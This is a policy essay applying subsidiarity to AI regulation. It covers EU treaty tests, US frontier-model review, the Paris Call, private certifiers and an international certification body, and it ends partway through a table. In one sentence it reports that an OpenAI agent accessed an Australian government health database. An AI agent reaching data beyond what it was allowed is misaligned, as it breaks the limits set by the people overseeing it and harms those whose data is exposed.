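# Subsidiarity in AI regulation: what nations should decide and what a global body should decide

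## What subsidiarity means and how it assigns decisions

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level of authority able to make it well. A higher authority acts only where lower ones cannot achieve the aim well enough, and it supports them without replacing them. Catholic social teaching gave the principle its modern form in 1931, and European governments wrote it into treaty law in 1992. Scholars have since asked whether it can also guide relations between states and world organisations. In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns which decisions national governments should make and which a global body should make. A global body here means an international organisation, existing or proposed, with some authority over AI across states.

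One such decision is whether a company may release a new frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In the United States, developers used to decide this themselves. An executive order then set up a voluntary review before release but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) was describing a de facto licensing system. The government had not published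 the system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Washington is only one of the authorities that could decide whether an AI model is released. California has its own frontier AI law, SB 53, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in applying it to matter across the country and abroad. People in Kenya or Brazil may use an American model, or suffer an attack carried out with one, without having any say in Washington or Sacramento. These effects are spillovers, meaning benefits or harms of one jurisdiction's decision that fall on people in others. A developer, a California regulator, a president and a world agency could each claim the release decision, and facts about the model can't determine whose claim is best. Choosing among them requires a rule for assigning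 decisions to levels of authority, such as subsidiarity.

Any law on frontier models also needs a way to tell which models it covers. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed this among the open questions about the American review. A common method is the compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. A regulator can estimate the number of operations before training begins, whereas tests for dangerous abilities need a model to test. But computation is a rough measure of ability. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models that lawmakers meant to cover.

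### From a papal letter to a treaty

Pope Pius XI set out the principle of subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) on labour and the social order. He complained that individualism had nearly destroyed the associations that once stood between individuals and the State, leaving the State overwhelmed by the work those associations used to do.

His remedy combines a ban with a duty to help. He wrote that it is an injustice to assign to a higher association "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do", and that every social activity ought to "furnish help" to the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". Subsidiarity gets its name from this duty, since the Latin *subsidium* means help. Suppose a small country's education ministry must choose which AI tutors its schools may use but has no engineers to test them. A world agency may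 not take over the choice, but it must lend the ministry testers or share test results.

Pius XI conceded that conditions had changed, so that only large associations could now do many things that small ones used to do. Anyone who argues that AI moves a decision upward relies on something like this concession and has to show that it fits the case. Pius XI also thought that a State free of lesser business would do better at the tasks that belong to it alone, which he listed as "directing, watching, urging, restraining". He urged nations to build pacts and institutions for economic cooperation, but his main subject was order inside a state. Others applied the principle to relations among states, and a papal encyclical addressed AI in 2026.

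*The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties*, a book chapter on the principle's legal history, traces the European principle to German federalist and liberal thought as well as to the encyclical, and allows that Europe might have reached a similar idea without the Church. The European version applies only to public authorities, while the Catholic one covers society as a whole. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* reports that the Parliament proposed a clause in 1984 that would have limited the European Community, the Union's forerunner, to tasks that states could carry out more effectively together than alone. The Single European Act of 1986 applied a similar test to environmental policy. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made the test general, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 put it in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union and added a reference to regional and local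 government.

### The two tests of Article 5(3)

The article is part of the European Union's *Common Provisions*. Outside the fields that belong exclusively to the Union, it allows the Union to act only if the action passes two tests. The insufficiency test is that the aims of the action "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States", at any level of government within them. The added-value test is that the Union can achieve those aims better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

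A proposal for global action has to pass both the insufficiency test and the added-value test. A single world laboratory might test medical chatbots more cheaply than 190 national regulators, but the proposal would still fail the insufficiency test if those regulators already test well enough. If no state can find out whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model, national action is insufficient. But a world agency without inspectors or a right of entry would find out no more, so a proposal to create one would fail the added-value test.

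Lawyers disagree about how many member states must be unable to achieve an aim before the Union may act. On one reading, the Union has to check whether one, several or all of its members could achieve the aim on their own. On another, it may act as soon as one or more of them lack the means. *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* gives an example in which both readings lead to the same result, a proposal for common minimum rules on the presumption of innocence. A single state unable to adopt the rules would have defeated the aim, so the proposal met the subsidiarity test on either reading. Some AI risks are similar, because even if every state but one keeps dangerous models under control, a model that leaks from that one state can still reach everybody.

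Another dispute is whether national action counts as insufficient when governments could solve a problem by an ordinary agreement among themselves. The wording of the Maastricht Treaty could be read to mean that the higher body should stay out in such cases, although that reading would have done little for European integration. The dispute matters for AI because few states host the leading developers, and those states could in principle coordinate without founding a new organisation.

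In 1992 European leaders meeting in Edinburgh agreed on guidelines for officials. Higher-level action was justified where an issue had cross-border aspects that states could not regulate satisfactorily, or where national action alone would breach the treaty or significantly damage other states' interests. Officials were also to look for clear benefits from the scale or effects of higher-level action. These guidelines leave somewhat less room for disagreement, but words such as "satisfactorily" and "significantly" leave most of the judgement to whoever applies them.

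### Conferral, proportionality, federalism and pre-emption

Conferral is the rule that a body has only the powers its members have given it. Under Article 5, conferral sets the limits of the Union's powers, while subsidiarity governs their use. Suppose a treaty let a world agency publish testing standards for frontier models and do nothing else. The agency could not forbid a release until governments amended the treaty, even if they all thought such a ban was best imposed at the world level.

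Proportionality is the rule that a measure must go no further than its aim requires. It limits how much an authority may do, while subsidiarity determines which authority should act. An agency with good reason to look for secret training could demand reports on large clusters of AI chips, but demanding reports on every office computer would be disproportionate, even if it were the right agency to act. European practice does not always separate the two principles. Some national parliaments have objected on grounds of subsidiarity when the Union chose a regulation, which applies directly, over a directive, which leaves states to choose the means.

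Under federalism, a constitution divides power between a centre and its regions, usually by listing powers. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016), in *Subsidiarity in Global Governance*, found no explicit reference to subsidiarity in the constitutions of Australia, Brazil, Canada or the United States, though the Swiss constitution has one. California could pass SB 53 because American states have their own lawmaking power, and nobody had to prove that a state was the lowest level able to do the job. Congress could also pass a frontier AI law within its own powers without first proving that California had failed.

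Pre-emption occurs when a higher level's law displaces a lower level's law on the same matter. If Congress passed a frontier AI law that displaced state rules, the displaced parts of SB 53 would lose their force, however well they had worked. Similarly, in many fields, European Union members may legislate only to the extent that the Union has not. Subsidiarity supplies reasons for or against higher-level action, and pre-emption is one possible consequence of such action. A higher authority can avoid pre-empting lower ones by setting a minimum standard and letting them demand more.

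### Carrying the principle to international law

International law traditionally rests on consent, so a treaty binds the states that agree to it. Consent is easy to apply, but Jachtenfuchs and Krisch point out that it gives no guidance on what states should agree to, and that it counts for less as an organisation moves away from what states originally agreed. They turn to subsidiarity for that guidance. Following the political philosopher Andreas Føllesdal, they define it as "a rebuttable presumption for the local", meaning that decisions stay at the lower level unless there are good reasons to move them up.

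Weak and strong versions of subsidiarity differ in how good the reasons for higher-level action must be. Under weak subsidiarity, any advantage is enough, such as a lower cost. Strong subsidiarity allows higher-level action only for weighty reasons and in exceptional cases. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch class Article 5(3) as weak because its test is effectiveness, and a higher level will often look more effective when a problem crosses borders.

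People accept different versions of subsidiarity depending on why they value local decisions. Someone who cares about efficiency values local knowledge and small-scale experiments, but will give them up when a central body can do the job more efficiently. Someone who cares about self-government has a reason to keep a decision at home even if outsiders would make it more competently. Cosmopolitan democrats, who want everyone significantly affected by a decision to share in it, are more willing to move cross-border matters to a higher level.

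Jachtenfuchs and Krisch favour the strong version as the general rule for world institutions. They accept the weak version for security and the environment, where one state's conduct can directly harm people in another. This exception covers only policies directly related to the harm, and neighbouring questions stay under the general rule. Their cases did not include AI, but the scheme applies readily to it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall under the weak version, so the case for a world rule would be fairly easy to make. States would keep control of rules on AI in classrooms unless there were a much stronger argument for a world rule. A global body with power over the pathogen risk would not gain power over the same model's effect on jobs.

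They are cautious about what the principle can achieve. Powerful states tend to resist it where they benefit from rules that mainly constrain others. It also works best on formal decisions by identifiable bodies, but much world governance happens through informal networks, best practices and soft pressure, where there may be no single decision to test. The American review of frontier models shows that this difficulty exists even within one country, because the arrangement is unpublished and nominally voluntary, which leaves a critic little to assess under either test. They also do not expect subsidiarity to become a general principle of international law soon, because it is well established in some fields, such as European human rights law, and barely present in others.

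Føllesdal has raised the more basic question of why states should be the units that count. The usual arguments for local decisions concern people, who know their own circumstances, have more influence in a small electorate and live with the results. Those arguments can favour a city or a province over a national government. They also apply much better to some states than to others. India's government decides for roughly three times as many people as the European Union does, yet the usual scheme counts India as the local level and the Union as a higher one. The arguments also give little support to a government that does not answer to its people. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch partly agree. They hesitate to presume in favour of the state on human rights, because national politics may be biased against the groups that need protection. A defender of states can reply that states have the courts, police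 and taxes that make a decision effective. That is a practical reason to start with states, but it is weaker where a state lacks those means or uses them against its own people.

### The burden of proof

Subsidiarity works mainly by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a decision to a higher level. If the case is weak, the decision stays where it is. In the European Union, a protocol requires the Commission, which proposes laws, to support its case with "qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators", and national parliaments can object. In a 2016 judgment, the Union's Court of Justice described its task as checking whether lawmakers were "entitled to consider, on the basis of a detailed statement", that the Union could do better than its member states. This burden is meant to restrain competence creep, the gradual growth of a higher body's powers beyond what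 its members intended to give it.

The principle leaves open what counts as "sufficient". That depends on the aim, so whoever words the aim can often determine the result. The German constitution of 1949 let the federation legislate for the sake of uniform living conditions across the country, but courts could not enforce this condition because drafters could write almost any law to meet it. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch see the same danger in Article 5(3): if central institutions have the final say on the goals, their interest in more power may prevail.

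The wording of the aim matters just as much with AI. If the aim is that nobody anywhere can download a model that helps to make a pathogen, national action is insufficient almost by definition, because one permissive state defeats that aim. If the aim is that each country's people get models tested to a standard of their own choosing, national action is sufficient wherever the government has competent testers. A reasonable government could hold both aims, but it would have to argue about them separately.

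*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI against tests from political theory, including subsidiarity. Rost rated American courts' use of software that predicts reoffending "adequate" for subsidiarity because each state decides whether to adopt it, and noted uneven standards as the drawback. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings. The "adequate" mark makes sense if the aim is to let each state run its own courts, but the uneven standards would count as a failure if the aim were equal treatment of defendants across the country.

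### Four kinds of authority

Deciding about AI can mean at least four things, which need not happen at the same level. An authority may set rules, such as which tests a frontier model must pass before release. It may check compliance by reading test reports or inspecting data centres. This is called verification when other states or a global body check that a state or company keeps a rule. An authority may enforce rules with fines, orders to withdraw a model or a ban on chip sales. It may also act in an emergency, for example by ordering a company to switch off a model within hours, before anyone has established the facts.

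The European Union already separates some of these powers. A directive binds each member state to a result but lets it choose the form and methods. The European Parliament noted in 2021 that local and regional authorities implement and use about 70 per cent of Union legislation, so EU law depends heavily on them.

The two tests therefore have to be applied separately to each kind of authority. Two rival governments might each write sound rules for their own developers, which would make national rule-making sufficient. But neither would trust the other's assurance that it was following those rules, so the case for giving verification to a global body can be strong even where the case for giving it rule-making is weak. The added-value test matters more for enforcement, because a global body without police or courts may punish a company less effectively than the state where the company has its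 offices.

Subsidiarity works least well in emergencies. A national authority near the servers can usually act fastest, but its order has no force abroad, and copies of the model may be running in twenty countries. The burden of proof is also hard to meet, because an emergency doesn't leave time to gather careful evidence about which level would do better. Governments that want a higher authority to have emergency powers have to settle beforehand what would trigger them, how long an order could last, and to whom the authority would have to justify it afterwards.

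## The view that legal authority should stay with states

Some people think no argument so far is strong enough to justify moving binding power over AI from states to a world body, whose orders a government or a company would have to obey. They accept that governments should talk, compare test results and warn each other of accidents.

Much of their case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but they could not remove the staff of a world agency, who would answer to a board of governments, some of them unelected. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He said that governments "accountable to the people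 they serve" should shape those decisions, and that this would take international cooperation.

However, governments are accountable only to their own voters. On the day Altman spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a government database of health statistics (de Mooij, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). OpenAI answers mainly to authorities in the United States, whom Australians cannot vote out.

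Countries also want different things from AI. A joke about a prophet is lawful in some countries and a crime in others, so a single global rule for chatbots would have to overrule one group. Officials close to the users may know more about how a system behaves in their country. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who identifies a language risk that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. Separate laws also let governments learn from each other. If one country requires outside audits and its neighbour relies on lawsuits, both can see after a few years which had fewer accidents, although differences in wealth and industry will make the comparison less reliable.

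National security gives governments another reason to keep control. A government that tests a model's hacking ability may end up with a list of working attacks on its own software. It would not willingly hand that list to an agency whose staff included a rival's citizens.

A mistake by a world regulator could affect every country at once. Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge has a one-in-five chance of missing a particular flaw. If every country relies on that test, there is a one-in-five chance that they all miss it. If five countries use unrelated but equally unreliable tests, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. This assumes that the tests fail independently and that any country that finds the flaw tells the others.

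The same kind of arithmetic can count against separate regulators. If twenty states each have a 5 per cent chance of letting a dangerous model leak, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The danger of a worldwide mistake is therefore a good reason to have many states test models separately, but a much weaker reason to make each state responsible for preventing leaks when a single leak would harm everybody.

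People who accept these arguments disagree about how states should coordinate. The US government rejects global governance outright. Others want national regulators to stay in charge but use common methods.

### The American rejection of global governance

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that in September the American delegation rejected calls for international oversight that many heads of state endorsed. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States in the Security Council. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* quotes him as totally rejecting efforts by international organisations to "assert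 centralized control and global governance of AI". A month earlier, UN members had unanimously endorsed a resolution on laying the groundwork for such governance. The Lexington Institute's sympathetic *Kratsios On AI* took his message to be that the UN would not dictate American policy.

His position was much the same a year later. In September 2026 he told the Council that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by de Mooij). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that "There is no global government" (IANS, 2026, *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'*), though he was attacking multilateralism in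 general.

The US government has since become more willing to discuss AI risks, at least with China. Within days of Kratsios's speech, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's replacement for the term AI, and the Chinese government on an AI dialogue. The agreement is consistent with the American position because a channel between two governments leaves every decision with one or the other.

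American policy at home has changed more. The government now reviews frontier models rather than relying on the market alone to control them. This change affects how we should judge Kratsios's position, which combined two arguments. The first, that nobody should slow AI down, applies to a national regulator as much as to a global one. Only the second, that no world body should regulate AI, bears on subsidiarity. Now that the government accepts some control at home, it has to defend the second argument separately, including to allies whose access to American models depends on its decisions.

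Russia and China have also appealed to national choice. Russia's deputy ambassador told the UN Security Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, though China also supports a larger role for the UN. Democratic accountability does little to support Russia's position, which has to rest on sovereignty or security.

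### Ball's case for private certifiers

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, would place much of the oversight of frontier AI below the level of a national regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving this work to private bodies that a government authorises and oversees. A frontier developer could opt in to oversight by one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused its models.

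Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital. If the developer had a certificate, the hospital could sue the criminal over the misuse but not the developer. A court would decide whether an uncertified developer shared the blame. Ball hopes this protection would persuade companies to join the scheme voluntarily. He is mainly concerned with the gravest harms, such as physical injury and loss of property through fraud or cyberattack, and he leaves civil rights and consumer protection law in place.

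Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because nobody yet knows which method of oversight works best. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He estimates that AI algorithms become about 400 per cent more efficient each year and, because hardware prices are also falling, expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, during a three-year treaty negotiation, the cost of a frontier capability would fall to a thousandth of what it was at the start. He also prefers to regulate the company instead of the model, since developers update models almost weekly and a threshold set for today's frontier will soon apply to much smaller firms.

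He does not dismiss international governance, but he thinks that it, like other frameworks such as liability law and controls on computing power, has shortcomings during the transition to advanced AI. He allows that a different regime may suit the period afterwards. His scheme relies on private bodies, which makes it closer to the Catholic form of subsidiarity than to the European one.

When certifiers compete, developers may favour whichever has the weakest requirements. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but their strength would depend on how closely the government watched the certifiers. The scheme does less about spillovers between countries. If an American legislature granted the protection from lawsuits, a Brazilian hospital suing in an American court could lose its claim under a law that no Brazilian had voted on.

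### National regulators with common methods

Komaitis worries instead that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He was responding to a September 2026 call by more than 30 states, most of them European, for mandatory testing, common standards and incident reporting. The states also proposed exploring a new international institution. Komaitis thinks the testing, standards and reporting are essential, but he doubts the proposal for an institution. He would first build expertise in many countries and then connect it.

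His model is the internet, which works across the world although no single organisation runs it. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let networks exchange data. Regional registries coordinate internet number resources, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates identifiers such as domain names. These bodies, each with a narrow job, developed as problems appeared, and expertise stayed spread among them.

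Komaitis finds a closer precedent in computer security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet, and nobody coordinated the response. The CERT Coordination Center followed, but it did not become a world authority on security. Countries, companies and universities formed their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave them a way to exchange information, such as warnings about weaknesses, without giving any team power over the others.

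He concedes that AI is different, since a few companies control much of the computing power and the most advanced systems. But the analogy is weaker than he allows. A network operator that ignored the common protocols could not exchange traffic, so the standards needed little enforcement. A developer that skips a safety test suffers no such loss and may reach the market sooner. Incident teams can also limit the damage from many attacks by sharing a fix, but a fix cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

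Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They call efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and prefer a "network of networks" of overlapping groups of governments, companies and experts. If one group stalls, another can carry on. The authors expect some groups to duplicate each other's work and welcome this because it creates natural experiments in which some efforts succeed and others fail. They expect the deepest cooperation among allies, since a wider group of countries would have less in common. But they do not think national action alone is enough. They also see the internet partly as a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy later.

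Kerry and colleagues also point out that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its connections. The work of maintaining it grows at the same rate. Ten national testing bodies form 45 possible pairs and thirty form 435, and if each pair had to negotiate how to share secret results, the network would soon become unmanageable. Common procedures avoid most of that work. Komaitis therefore asks for shared standards on evaluation and data handling, accreditation for institutions that can be trusted with frontier systems, and controlled access to the models.

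Common methods also make results easier to compare. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute in Nairobi that allows one attempt will record success 20 per cent of the time. An institute in London that allows ten independent attempts, and counts any success, will record it about 89 per cent of the time. A minister comparing the two figures might think they described different models. But if every institute uses the same test, they may all miss the same flaw, and the network loses some of the protection that separate regulators offer. Institutes could sensibly agree on how to report results while leaving room for different tests.

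Governments have already built part of this network through their AI safety and security institutes, which Kerry and colleagues trace to the British government's 2023 conference at Bletchley Park. The institutes' international network began work in November 2024 with the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together in several languages and compared their methods. The network can't block a release or compel a company to hand over a model, so any such power has to come from a member's own law.

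Access to models is therefore a weak point, because an institute in a country without frontier developers needs the consent of a foreign company, and perhaps of that company's government. It is unclear whether the US government would have to consent, because the American review has not been published.

### The Paris Call clause by clause

The most recent attempt to unite governments and developers around common methods is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as did four civil society representatives. The list stayed open, and a day later the Government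 of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but named only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. So some of the most important American companies made safety promises that their own government did not make.

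The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the signatories' declaration that frontier models cross borders in their development, use and effects, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories then name three areas of consensus: predictable regulation, quick results on urgent matters such as transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. The published copies differ on one point. The Élysée's French text and the Dutch copy include verification among the urgent matters, but the Canadian copy does not. The Dutch copy, which sets out the commitments in full, does not assign anyone to verify them.

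The signatories' first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of human control. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. They also recognise that the institutes' network can make methods more comparable and open them to more countries. This is close to what Komaitis asked for a month earlier.

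In the second commitment, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This clause keeps legal authority with states, but it also makes the promise only as strong as the national standards behind it. If a country has adopted none, its developers have nothing to comply with. Policy makers recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but they do not agree on whose courts would hear a claim.

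Developers make more specific promises under the same heading. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to having mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, even during training and internal use. But they did not agree on when they would have to use these mechanisms, so a company could install one, decide that a worrying result did not justify using it, and still meet its commitment.

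The developers acknowledge the danger that users will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They agree that it is important to address this danger without losing the benefits of openness, but they propose no particular remedy. They also recognise the importance of continuous monitoring, internal attempts to make models misbehave, and protection for their own researchers, and they commit to working on clear governance with independent oversight.

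Under the third commitment, the signatories agree to share information and build early-warning systems. They describe rapid alerts as essential but promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. Policy makers promise more firmly to provide confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation.

None of these clauses carries a deadline or a penalty, and no outside body has a right to inspect a signatory. The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had argued that voluntary principles are sooner or later neglected, evaded or met with indifference. CeSIA wanted governments to agree on red lines for AI and have a body like the International Atomic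 Energy Agency check compliance.

The wording of the Call supports much of this criticism. Developers promise to disclose risks, such as a new model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, but no clause sets a level of danger at which they must withhold a model. The Call may still be useful if it leads companies to publish comparable results, because legislators could then see what each developer considers feasible and write that into national law.

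### When an important state declines

The main objection to leaving authority with states is that voluntary coordination fails when one important state refuses to take part. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate that total investment in AI is $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China, and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. If the United States and China stay out, careful rules in countries such as Norway and Canada will not cover most frontier development. Developers elsewhere may also resist costly rules that their largest competitors don't have to follow.

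Defenders of state authority reply that a treaty fails in the same case, because it also depends on consent. A government that will not sign a declaration that carries no penalties is unlikely to ratify a treaty that does. The Paris Call even reached some companies that a treaty would have missed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign it without their government. A treaty would have bound American companies only if the United States had joined.

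This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a treaty to overcome outright refusal. It works less well when governments are willing to accept limits but do not trust each other to keep them. Suppose two rivals would each stop training a dangerous kind of model if they knew the other had stopped. Under a voluntary arrangement, either could invite inspectors and then send them away as soon as the inspectors became suspicious. A treaty can give inspectors a right of entry and require months of notice before a state withdraws. It can also take effect only once both rivals have ratified it, so neither gives up an advantage while the other stays out.

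A government could still break such a treaty, but the other side would have a better chance of finding out in time to respond. The value of a treaty therefore depends partly on why a state is holding back. In his speeches, Kratsios seems to object on principle, and a better inspection system would not change that. The incident channel with China suggests that, on a narrower set of problems, Washington already sees a need to deal with a government it does not trust.

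## The view that a global body should set standards and states should enforce them

Governments can ignore test results even when they share testing methods. Some writers would therefore give a global body the power to set a minimum standard for frontier models. A state that fell short would lose some of its trade with states that met the standard. Everything else would stay national, so a developer would still apply to its own government for a licence, admit that government's inspectors and answer to its courts.

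Supporters argue that this division fits subsidiarity best because setting standards and enforcing them should be tested separately for whether national action is insufficient and whether global action would add value. National minimum rules are insufficient because a dangerous model from a state with lax rules can reach people in a state with strict ones, and no state can create a common minimum alone. Punishment can stay with the state where a company has its offices, which already has police and courts. A European directive divides authority in a similar way.

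The need for secrecy is another reason to use national inspectors. To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may have to learn how the company trained it, and governments fear that international staff would pass that knowledge to rivals. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe national regulators as a "firewall" between developers and the global body.

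### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states with legal authority over developers, rather than companies or models. They took the idea from bodies that already audit states in aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering, which they consider largely successful. Their scheme covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to take much longer.

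The IAIO would begin by writing standards together with national regulators. In the example that the authors work out, each state has to require three kinds of licence:

- A developer needs a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations. Before training, it tells its regulator what method, data and hardware it will use. The developer or an outside evaluator assesses the risks, and the regulator controls access to the finished model.
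- A company that trains models above a set amount of computation needs a licence of its own, which depends on its security and its past compliance.
- A data centre with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips needs a licence to operate. It has to account for every chip it buys, report customers who train frontier models and turn away unlicensed ones.

A data centre just below the example size limit could still train a model that needs a licence, because a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the example threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days. The authors expected regulators to adjust the computation threshold as training methods improved.

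IAIO auditors would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and could enforce them, so a state with an excellent statute but no competent inspectors should fail. Even rich governments may find this difficult. The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers argued in *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026) that Europe must expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it.

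The IAIO could not fine anyone. Its certificates would matter because states would pass laws that refer to them. Certified states would refuse AI products whose supply chains ran through an uncertified state, and could stop exporting advanced chips and models to such states. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law permits this because it has exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security, as long as the measures are not disguised protectionism.

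In a stronger version, a state could not obtain a certificate unless its own law imposed these trade restrictions. Treaties often go unenforced because every member hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing an offender. Under this version, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to make a political effort to prevent it. However, the founding states would need more political will at the start.

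### One company and one uncertified state

Suppose the IAIO has certified Canada, and an imaginary company called Northlight wants to train a frontier model there. Northlight sends its plan to the Canadian regulator and rents 20,000 chips from a licensed data centre. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips complete 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, which the regulator can check against the plan. Tests then show that the model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen. The regulator blocks the release until Northlight fixes the problem, and a Canadian court hears the company's appeal. IAIO staff never see the model, but when they next audit Canada, they check whether its regulator handles such cases properly.

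Varland, an imaginary state without a licensing law, hopes to attract developers with light regulation. Northlight could save money by training its next model there, but certified states would then refuse the model. A Varland carmaker that put a locally trained model in its cars could also lose sales in those states, and Varland's data centres would struggle to buy chips.

Whether this changes Varland's policy depends on how much its developers sell to certified states. Suppose light regulation saves the developers 10 per cent of their revenue. If certified states buy 30 per cent of what they sell, the developers lose three times as much revenue as they save when Varland stays out. If certified states buy only 5 per cent, Varland does better by staying out.

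Varland could join by building a regulator, or it could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies on its behalf while its own courts kept the power to punish. The second arrangement is close to the help Pius XI had in mind, because it gives a small state the inspectors it lacks without taking over its legal authority. It may also make the state's assurances more believable. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared the agency's work to lift inspection, where a notice would carry less weight if the building's owner had checked the lift.

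Still, Varland's choice is less free than it looks. The proposed scheme does not need a treaty that gives the IAIO specific powers, so formally the rule of conferral poses no problem. But Varland would lose trade under a standard it had never accepted. A small state that imports all its chips would keep its legal authority over AI but have little practical freedom to use it. The proposal calls for states without frontier developers to have seats on the board, which would help only if those seats came with real influence over the standard.

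### The four models of Ho and colleagues

Certification is one version of a broader type of institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) sorts the international work that AI may require into four models. The models are idealised, and existing organisations could take on some of the roles.

| Model | Main work | Precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
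| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | The aviation, nuclear and anti-money-laundering bodies | Slow standard-setting; states unwilling to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spread of dangerous technology; weak infrastructure in poorer countries |
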